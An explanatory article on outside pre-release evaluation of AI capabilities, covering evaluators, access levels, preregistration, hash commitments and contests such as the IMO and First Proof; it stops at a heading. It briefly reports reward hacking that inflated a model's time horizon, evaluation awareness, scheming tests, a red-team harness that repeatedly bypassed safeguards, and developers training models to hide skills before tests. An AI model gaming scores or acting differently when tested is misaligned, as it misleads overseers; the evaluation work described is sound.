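# Transparency of outside and public evaluations of AI capabilities before release

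## How outside evaluation before release works

In an outside evaluation before release, an organisation other than the developer runs or checks a test of an AI model before the public has access to it. Many of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer network, rather than what it tends to do or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI has let outside groups test its unreleased models since GPT-4 in 2023, and the British and American governments have since set up their own testing bodies.

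Outside evaluation is a response to the developer's position as both the best-informed party and an interested one. The developer knows the most about its model because it has the training data, the discarded versions and the internal tests that went badly. But it also benefits when the results look good, since high scores on useful skills bring in customers and low scores on dangerous ones remove a barrier to release. Anthropic, in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), describes its safety tests as part of deciding whether a model is ready to deploy, and acknowledges that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it.

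A developer can mislead readers without lying. It can publish the best of several runs, or report scores only for a model with its safeguards switched on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the second practice makes the system look less dangerous than it may prove to be once someone bypasses the safeguards. A reader who has only the company's figures cannot tell these cases from honest reporting.

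### Choosing an evaluator

A test usually begins when the developer picks an evaluator from a small field. METR, a Californian research nonprofit, studies how far models can work on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Apollo Research, a London organisation, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people overseeing it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, Apollo's *Scheming research* lists tests of strategic deception and sabotage that compared the model with its own pre-release checkpoints, which are versions saved during training.

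Other evaluators specialise in particular dangers. Irregular, a security company called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests hacking skills, and the nonprofit SecureBio maintains a test of practical virology. Gray Swan, a commercial firm, writes its own benchmarks and runs new models on them as they come out. It reports each model's results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Questions that the developer never sees are called a held-out test set. Firms also build tests for governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risk that Scale AI made with the American government's testing centre.

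That centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST, the federal standards agency, as MacKenzie recorded in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In May 2026 CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, and ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The British body has changed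 less. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials, AISI.

### From contract to release

The evaluator and developer then sign a contract. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's. OpenAI's evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, either money or free use of its models, regardless of their findings, though some decline it. They may publish their work for non-commercial purposes if it reveals nothing confidential and OpenAI approves in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model version, so evaluators can disclose almost nothing before launch without OpenAI's consent. Evaluators and developers still disagree about such publication rights.

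Careful evaluators do much of their work before testing the model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes writing, reviewing and approving both the experiments and a draft report in advance, and compares this to preregistration in science. The plan sets out the tasks, the human or machine baselines, the scoring rules, the kinds of main claims the team expects to make, and a protocol for drawing out the model's abilities. The team leaves the exact prompts and settings open because it can't choose them well without trying the model.

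The developer then gives outside evaluators access to a checkpoint. Those testing OpenAI's o3 received early checkpoints and later the launch candidates, according to the company's answer in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). By contrast, Apollo Research recalls in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Beyond the product itself, UK AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers. It also wants a guarantee that the company will not log its questions, because logging may expose a held-out test set.

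Once evaluators have access to a model, they try to bring out its best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, a process called elicitation. This matters because a model may fail a task either because it cannot do it or because the evaluator set it up badly. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on the UK institute's simulated networks for hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at the top of that range, so such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

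Scoring is simple when success can be checked directly, such as when a model must retrieve a hidden string of text from a target computer. For open-ended answers, human experts mark the work, or a second language model marks it using a rubric that experts wrote. The institute calibrates these automatic graders against experts' scores, and does not draw strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Its pilot scheme has three tiers. The first consists of automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, a second tier adds manual elicitation and some expert probing, which takes another week or two. The third tier involves a full attack on the model by experts, and sometimes trials of how much the model helps human users. It can take several weeks.

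The developer receives the findings first. It can then strengthen safeguards before launch and read what the evaluator proposes to publish. OpenAI reviews such texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under principles OpenAI issued in September 2026, developers get time to fix the problems found before publication and can request redactions. Developers can also give evaluators information at this stage. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

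The developer normally summarises the outside tests in its system card, the document in which it reports tests of a model at release, and the evaluator may publish a longer report of its own. The developer makes the release decision. UK AISI considers the science too new for an outside test to certify a system as safe, so the developer considers the evaluator's results as evidence alongside its own.

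Some outside reviewers assess a developer's test methods instead of testing the model themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI needed to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training it further. Few outside groups could run experiments of that size, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method over several weeks. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers companies instead of single models and draws on access to their most capable internal systems. METR intends to repeat the exercise on a schedule independent of releases.

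The newest variant is embedded evaluation, in which an outside organisation's staff work inside the developer with access meant to approach that of employees. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit lab, has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

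### Three kinds of claim

Outside tests can take the same model through the same steps for different purposes. OpenAI divides the claims that these tests support into three kinds and argues that each needs its own set-up. Much of the set-up is the harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model works on a task.

In capability elicitation, evaluators try hard to make a system succeed at a task to find out whether it can, so they should use the strongest harness that a capable user could reasonably assemble. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in the model's context window, so an evaluator who left that feature out would have underestimated the model.

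Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections withstand a given attacker, so the evaluator has to attack as that attacker would. The UK institute's experts found one method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the method on every turn, even after the system blocked them. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could have assessed only the safeguards' resistance to unskilled misuse.

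A comparison measures how different models perform under equivalent conditions. The evaluator holds the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one harness or a small set chosen beforehand. METR's time horizon works this way. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new software, it reported the change and retested models so that readers would not mistake the effects of the new setup for new abilities.

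Results from one kind of evaluation do not support other kinds of claims well. A model may score low in a comparison because the shared test harness suits it poorly, and its refusals in a safeguard test do not show what it could do without the safeguards. Readers therefore need to know which claim a score was meant to support in order to interpret it.

### Access and time

How strongly an evaluator can support any of these claims depends on the access the developer gives it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things that people often group together as "access": access to the model, information about it, and time.

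With black-box access, evaluators can ask the model questions and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities (the model's estimates of how likely each next token is), and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens all the internals to evaluators, including activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and gradients (the signals that guide its training). Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, but others often call it grey-box.

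Deeper access lets evaluators estimate a model's abilities more accurately. Log-probabilities reduce random variation in results, so an evaluator learns more from fewer samples, and further training can expose abilities that prompts miss. Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an outsider can work out some features of a model's design from its log-probabilities alone. As of January 2026, the authors knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

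Access to information covers training data, the deployed configuration, the company's internal test results and its safeguards. The paper combines all this into three access levels and matches them to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term in detail.

| Access level | Model access | Examples of information | Time |
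|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the model's reasoning | System prompt; dangerous topics in the training data; list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with further training on the evaluator's data and log-probabilities | Sampling settings; description of the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box, with activations, gradients and custom training methods | Breakdown of training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

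In practice, outside evaluators have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days, and many have had little. Charnock and colleagues put outside evaluators' access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about a week, well short of even the lowest level in the table. By the UK institute's tiers, a week is enough to run a round of automated tests and perhaps check them, but it leaves little time to investigate surprising results. The three dimensions also cannot fully substitute for one another. A complete description of the training data will not reveal a hidden trigger that evaluators could find only by inspecting the model's internals, and an evaluator with a week has no time to read a thousand pages of internal results.

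### What can be made public

Everything so far can happen in private. A developer or evaluator that wants to show its work to the public has five separate things it could disclose:

- the plan: the claim under test, the tasks, the scoring rules and any threshold that would count as alarming;
- the conduct of the test: who ran it, for how long, with what access, and what went wrong;
- the exact system tested: the checkpoint, its settings, tools, harness and safeguards;
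- the results, including failed and disqualified runs;
- the decision that the results informed, such as a release, a delay or an added safeguard, with the reasons.

OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports cover most of this, including the number of retries and the cost per successful attempt, but its list does not include the decision. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

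Developers might make a capability claim more believable through arrangements that differ in which of the five they expose. Pre-announcement exposes the plan. Before anyone knows the results, the developer or evaluator states publicly that there will be a test and how they will run and score it. People can then notice if they later drop an awkward measure. The UK institute's preregistration has this effect only within the institute, unless it publishes the plan in advance.

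An observer panel is a group of outsiders who check how a test proceeds without running it themselves. They can confirm, for example, that nobody coached the model or repeated a failed attempt without disclosing it. They can confirm which model was tested only if the developer gives them a way to identify the checkpoint, because they cannot tell which model is answering by watching a screen.

Press access reveals only the parts of the conduct and results that journalists witness and choose to report. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. It can cover all five items, including the decision, but it usually relies on non-public information that the developer shows only to the auditor. Everyone else receives a conclusion and must judge how far to trust it. Proposals for formal assurance levels are meant to address this problem.

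### Credible results and valid results

A result is credible when outsiders have reason to believe that the testers obtained it honestly, and valid when the test measures what the testers claim it measures. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks what any such experiment measured and which claims that supports. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes construct validity (whether a test captures the ability it is supposed to capture) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to the outside world). The network advises evaluators to define the ability precisely before they choose a benchmark.

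An evaluation result can be credible without being valid. METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 initially suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or its scoring to get credit without doing the work. Excluding those runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. No person had cheated, so observers could have watched every run and truthfully certified the first figure. Observers also don't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, if the model then behaves differently than it would in use.

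Conversely, a company may run an excellent test, on fresh questions and with full view of the model's internals, but offer outsiders only its word for the results. Outsiders cannot rule out that this is common. Bringing in an independent tester helps less if the details stay private. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complained that METR and Apollo had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment but that the wider research community could not corroborate the results. Deeper access makes a test more valid, but it tends to come with a stricter confidentiality agreement, which leaves outsiders less to check.

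## The case for announcing tests in advance and admitting observers

The case for openness is that readers can believe a result without trusting the company that benefits from it. This requires the tester to commit publicly to a test plan before anyone knows the result, and outsiders to check that the test follows the plan. A developer that accepts both conditions gives up its easiest ways of improving a result, such as repeating a test until it comes out well.

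Most practical experience comes from mathematics and programming, where developers have made large claims for unreleased models and outsiders know how to check the answers. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), notes that little of the public evidence in these fields comes from controlled tests. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because readers learn how many problems a model solved but not how many it tried. A company reporting on dangerous capabilities has the opposite motive, since it would rather publish the model's weakest run than its strongest, but its readers lack the same information.

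In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems and disclosed that it had put about 4,000 to its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That is about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement, so knowing the total makes a large difference to how impressive the successes look. However, OpenAI supplied its prompts for only ten of the proofs, and readers cannot judge how much guidance the model had on the rest.

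### Committing to a plan

A useful test plan is specific enough for outsiders to notice if the tester breaks it. It covers the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts and the publication of the results. A developer that announces only that it will test a model for hacking skills, without these details, has committed itself to almost nothing.

The announcement should also state the claim being tested, because companies tend to widen their claims once they have a good score. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. Some developers have gone on to claim graduate-level scientific reasoning, which the score does little to support. Stating the narrow claim beforehand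 would make it harder for a developer to broaden it later.

The plan can list the tasks or, if they have to stay secret, explain who will choose them and how. It should also name the markers and say how they will handle unclear cases. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems, is a good model. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which referees chose between four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. They separated minor from major revisions by asking themselves whether they would need to see the corrected version. The scoring rules should also cover reward hacking. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved once METR excluded the affected runs. If a tester decides on such an exclusion in advance, readers needn't wonder whether it chose the rule to get a particular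 result.

A tester can make more than one attempt, as long as it fixes the number of attempts and the budget beforehand and reports every result. Reporting all of ten attempts is as honest as reporting a single attempt, and for a dangerous capability ten are usually more informative, since an attacker can also try ten times. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, gives each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. Of the first five models tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others zero. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, also lists solutions that anyone finds by other means, but keeps them separate from the scored runs.

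A fixed budget also limits how hard the tester tries, so a low score under that budget is weak evidence that a model is harmless. UK AISI leaves the exact prompts open, which is a reasonable compromise because the tester can still commit to a procedure and a budget for elicitation.

The commitment to publish is probably the one developers will like least. Teams entering First Proof's second round had to agree, before anyone had a score, that the organisers could publish all outputs, logs and code on 10 June 2026. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), a notice from the mathematics centre that hosted the marking, announced the date of the results and promised the referees' reports along with them. Because of that announcement, people would have noticed if the organisers had withheld the results.

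### How a hash fixes a document

Testers often cannot publish a whole plan, because it contains the questions or the answers. A cryptographic hash lets them commit to a document without showing it to anyone:

1. The tester finishes the document, for example an answer key, and adds a long random string to it.
2. The tester runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
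3. The tester publishes those 64 characters, with the date, somewhere that it cannot later edit.
4. After the test, the tester releases the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the two strings.

Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hashes match, the released file is therefore the one that existed on the date of publication. The random string prevents people from working out short answers from the hash. Without it, if the key to a question were just "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

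A matching hash does not prove that the plan was sensible or that the tester followed it. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of five different plans and later reveal only the one that suited the results. To prevent this, the announcement should say that there is only one plan and where its hash is published, and the tester should publish any later amendment the same way, with a reason.

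In the nearest real case, *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research questions in February 2026, put the encrypted answers on the project's website, and promised to release them on 13 February. Encryption hides the answers until their owner releases the key, and it usually also stops the owner from changing them later. Under some schemes, though, a cheat can prepare a file that decrypts to different texts with different keys. Publishing a hash of the answers as well would prevent this.

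Developers could use hashes too. A company about to try its model on 4,000 open problems could first post a hash of the list, so that readers could later confirm that the total included all the failures. It could also hash a checkpoint's weights file, so that observers with access to the file could confirm which model they are watching. More elaborate cryptography may let outsiders verify a test on a model that stays private, but a hash alone cannot.

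Each device deals with a particular fault and leaves others untouched:

| Device | Fault it excludes | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules published or hashed beforehand | Changing the scoring to suit the results | Bad rules; poor judgement in applying them |
| Hashed answer key | Altering the key after the test | Someone leaking the key before the test |
| Fixed number of attempts, all logged | Choosing the best run | Private rehearsals on similar tasks |
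| New questions, hidden until the test | Memorised or leaked answers | Training for that type of question |
| Observers, or organisers who run the test | Coaching and extra attempts within their sight | Anything on the developer's own servers |
| Publication date agreed beforehand | Burying a bad result | Edited reports; tests that nobody announced |

### What silence reveals

Announcing a test also changes what people can infer when no result appears. For example, suppose that 20% of new models have some dangerous capability, and that a test detects it in 80% of those models but gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest.

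Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 harmless ones. The other 760 models get favourable reports, and 40 of those are dangerous. A reader who sees a favourable report should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 5% (40/760).

If developers publish only favourable reports and the public knows that all 1,000 tests took place, a silent developer must have one of the 240 flagged models. Since 160 of these are dangerous, silence raises the chance that its model is dangerous to 160/240, or about 67%. An unfavourable report would have raised it to the same figure, so a developer gains nothing by withholding one.

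If developers test only half of their models and nobody knows which half, silence is much weaker evidence of danger, because developers with bad results can hide among those that never ran a test. The 500 untested models include 100 dangerous ones. The test flags 120 of the 500 tested models, and 80 of those are dangerous. That makes 620 silent cases, 180 of them dangerous, so silence raises the chance that a model is dangerous to only 180/620, or about 29%.

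The same figures show why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a developer privately runs the test three times and publishes one favourable run if it gets any. If the test's errors are independent from run to run, a dangerous model has about a 49% chance of at least one favourable result, up from 20% with a single run. After a favourable report, a reader who knew of this practice would put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 11%, while a reader who assumed a single run would put it at about 5%.

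This example assumes that published reports are true, which is why observers are needed as well as announcements. It also assumes that every silence follows a bad result. If one announced test in ten is cancelled for innocent reasons, such as a technical fault, silence raises the chance to only about 52%. A good plan would therefore require the tester to announce any cancellation and give the reason.

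A third of the flagged models in the example are harmless, but their developers would face the same suspicion as the others. If announcements were voluntary, a cautious company might therefore prefer never to announce a test, and would then be one of the 620. The calculation supports a rule or firm custom that every major model has an announced test more strongly than it supports voluntary announcements.

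### The Mathematical Olympiad and the programming finals

So far, developers have come closest to announced tests of unreleased models by entering competitions meant for humans. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems a year for secondary-school students. Its date, format and 42-point scale are public, but its problems are secret until the exam, so an AI company can't choose the questions or change the scale.

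In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported scoring 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios's *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote for Google, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that IMO coordinators had graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI arranged its own marking by three former medallists, who graded the answers independently and agreed on the scores, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. By OpenAI's own account, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

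OpenAI announced its score on the Saturday, soon after the students' results came out, and Google waited until Monday. Willison quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the IMO's board had asked AI companies not to announce their results until independent experts had verified them. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the company had spoken to the IMO before announcing. Outside verification takes time, so a company that arranges its own verification can announce first.

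The official grading was also less formal than it sounds. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Students' scripts are marked more slowly, using confidential marking schemes and discussion among coordinators, and no formal rules governed the AI entries. In *IMO 2025* (2025), another of that year's graders called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". However, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's score. Google also put its solutions online, where any mathematician can check them, so the dispute over the marking matters less than it might in another field.

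The larger gap is in what outsiders could verify about how the models produced their answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including the computing power, any human involvement and whether the results were reproducible. Google's announcement carries a similar note. The official entry gave readers better grounds to think the proofs were right, but in both cases they had only the company's word on the number of attempts and on human help. OpenAI could also have tried the problems, failed and said nothing, which is the situation behind the 29% figure.

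Companies still rely on the IMO's authority. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores, and Xiaohongshu referred to the IMO's "official judging process", according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has gone further and published rules for a separate track for AI models. Under IOAI (2026), organisations take part remotely, and each may nominate a member of the track's jury, subject to approval. Written rules are better than improvised marking, but these rules give entrants some say in who sits on the jury that hears their results.

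The 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) had tighter supervision. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's model competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the human teams. It solved 10 of the 12 problems within the five-hour limit. *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12, and that an official judge assessed its submissions at the same time as the students'. Because judging took place during the contest, neither company could spend a week looking for better answers or argue about the scoring afterwards.

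Judges who see only submissions still learn little about the system behind them. Google's system used several agents that proposed solutions, tested them and tried again, so choosing among attempts was part of its design. That is legitimate if the company discloses it, but Lin and Cheng do not give the number of agents. *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* credits 11 of OpenAI's solutions to GPT-5 and the last to an experimental model, which would mean no single model earned the perfect score. As at the IMO, the organisers confirmed Google's solutions but did not validate its system or processes.

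### First Proof

First Proof began with the same weakness and then removed most of it. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone had about a week to try the ten questions before the organisers published the answers. The questions came from the organisers' own research, and the answers had never appeared online. A small risk of leaks remained because the organisers had first tried the questions on commercial models. They had opted out of sharing data for training, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

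OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions while the model was still in training, and disclosed its methods in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought at least five answers were probably correct. It had also believed a sixth was, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and others analysed the proof. The organisers had fixed the questions and answers in advance, which helped to expose this mistake, but they did not control retries or human help.

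The organisers ran the second round themselves. They announced it on 14 March 2026, kept the problems hidden, and tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June. Each system ran on a fresh cloud machine that First Proof controlled, had 24 hours, and got one attempt with no further interaction. Thirty experts marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The organisers also reported that one system failed to produce an answer to one problem for technical reasons.

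They also had the problems' contributors write down in advance how hard each problem was and what would be new about a solution. Richard Schwartz, who had earlier proved a related result, wrote that an AI could either find its own proof or recognise his earlier paper and adapt it, and that only a proof unlike his own would greatly impress him. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting the published proof. Without Schwartz's statement, enthusiasts could easily have exaggerated this success afterwards, and sceptics could easily have dismissed it.

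Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy in this round as "near-guaranteed". The researchers could see everything on their own machine, but the commercial models still ran on the developers' servers. The approach also takes a lot of expert time. The thirty referees had to mark 39 solutions, and Abouzaid told Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check.

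The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, software from an academic team that calls several commercial models, answered 9 of the 10 problems correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 7. Kimi K3, the first system in the project to use a model with downloadable weights, got none right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores as 4 for MerLean, an academic entry, and 3 for Siege, which Anthropic supplied. The organisers had introduced negative marks for wrong answers, and Siege declined to answer five problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the prompts, code, logs and referees' reports, so outsiders can check how the test was run as well as the scores.

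Anthropic and OpenAI both donated to the project and had systems in this round. First Proof describes the donations as unrestricted and, in the second round, did not use such money to pay its editors or directors. Readers don't have to rely on that assurance alone, because the marked solutions are public.

First Proof's main limitation for evaluation before release is that it tests only models that are already available. Moskowitz reports that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use. An evaluator could use the same procedure on an unreleased checkpoint, sending it hidden questions with one attempt and an agreed publication date, but outsiders could not repeat the test until the model came out.

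### ARC Prize Verified

First Proof assembles new referees for every round, while ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, has set up a standing panel of outsiders for its ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Companies announce ARC-AGI scores when they launch products, but they often use different questions and prompting methods, so the scores are hard to compare. Under the ARC Prize Verified programme, the foundation recognises only scores from its own official tests on a hidden test set. A model that goes through the process is listed on the official leaderboard, and its developer gets a badge to display.

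The academic panel started with four members: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. Their job is to oversee the protocol for the hidden test set, audit the foundation's methods and help write open guidance on good practice. The foundation does not promise that a panel member will watch each run, so the badge mainly means that the foundation tested the model by a method the panel had reviewed.

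The foundation simultaneously announced donations from five AI laboratories to pay for the third generation of the benchmark. The foundation scores models from the laboratories that fund it. It says that the money does not influence testing or verification, and that all the donors have accepted its standard testing policy. That may well be true, and the panel makes it harder to change the method to favor a donor. But the panel's listed duties do not include the foundation's finances, and the foundation itself recruits the panel.

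A developer could also log hidden questions as they pass through its servers, so a hidden test set is most convincing the first time it is used.

### Preparing for an announced test

One objection to announcing tests in advance is that developers can prepare for them. Google did so for the 2025 Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart report that the company gave its model additional training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The model did solve the five problems, and students also train for the Olympiad. But its score is less informative about how it would do on mathematics nobody had prepared it for.

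When a test measures dangerous capabilities, a company could use advance notice to hide a skill instead of improving it. A company that learns in March of a virology test in June could train its model to refuse virology questions or answer them badly. The evaluator might then report that the model lacked an ability that a malicious user could restore with a little more training.

Supporters of announced tests reply that the plan can be public while the questions stay hidden. The Olympiad has always worked this way, and First Proof published its rules more than two months before it ran its second round. A tester can include a hash of the hidden questions in the announcement, so the developer can later check that nobody swapped in harder ones after seeing how the model performed.

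Hiding the questions deals well with memorised answers but only partly with training for a whole subject. Hidden virology questions won't help much if the developer has taught the model to refuse everything about viruses. To test such a model, the evaluator needs the helpful-only version and the ability to train the model further. The developer has to grant both, and announcing the test doesn't ensure that it will.

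New questions are also scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in their first paper that a typical mathematician might produce and solve only a few suitable ones a year. Changing the questions makes results harder to compare over time. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, describes an exact comparison of AI results from one year to the next as essentially impossible because the exam varies so much.

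FrontierMath Erdős avoids some of these difficulties by using problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them. Its questions can be public because there is no answer to leak, and a computer program checks the proofs, so the tester doesn't need thirty referees for each new model. But the questions become less useful as they are solved, and Epoch AI has counted 17 as solved since it chose them. As of 29 October 2026, every model it had tested had training data that ended before the first of those solutions appeared, but later models may have been trained on them.

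## The case for press access and public demonstrations

Most of the public will never read what expert panels like First Proof's referees write, and supporters of press access want journalists and ordinary users to see tests for themselves. Most reporters don't depend on AI research for their careers, so they have less reason than a specialist to stay on good terms with a developer. They also reach people who would never open a system card. A company can't quietly drop a failure that an audience has watched. When OpenAI's Dots agents stumbled in a live demonstration, The American Bazaar focused on the failure in *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026).

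Press and public access takes four main forms:

- In a live demonstration, the developer runs its own system in front of an audience and usually picks the task.
- In a public contest, organisers let large numbers of people try the systems on set challenges.
- Under an embargo, the developer gives selected reporters early access, and they agree not to publish before a set time.
- In a newsroom test, journalists use the system themselves and decide what to try.

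Witnesses have the least control in a demonstration and the most in a newsroom test. Even then, the developer normally supplies the system and can decide how to configure it.

### Chess machines with hidden players

The Mechanical Turk shows how much a witness can miss. Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited the machine, a cabinet with a life-size figure that seemed to play chess by itself, in 1770. Before a game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors to show the audience the machinery. A chess master hidden inside shifted out of view as the doors opened, then moved the pieces with levers and magnets. Exhibitors continued the act on and off until a fire destroyed the machine in 1854.

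The audience saw real machinery, and the Turk played well, but the exhibitor decided which doors to open and in what order, so nobody saw the whole interior at once. Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued in 1836 that the Turk was a fraud, but part of his reasoning was bad, because he claimed that a true machine would never lose. Better evidence came from outside the show. A Baltimore newspaper reported that two youths had seen the operator, William Schlumberger, climbing out of the machine, and the son of the Turk's last owner published the first full explanation in 1857.

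A later machine, Mephisto, is a closer parallel to modern AI. Charles Gumpel first showed it in London in 1878, and a chess master controlled it from another room through mechanical and electrical connections. An audience could have searched the figure and found nobody. Searching the laptop in an AI demonstration would be similarly uninformative, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, where a person could in principle intervene or a different model could answer.

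### Deep Blue and its logs

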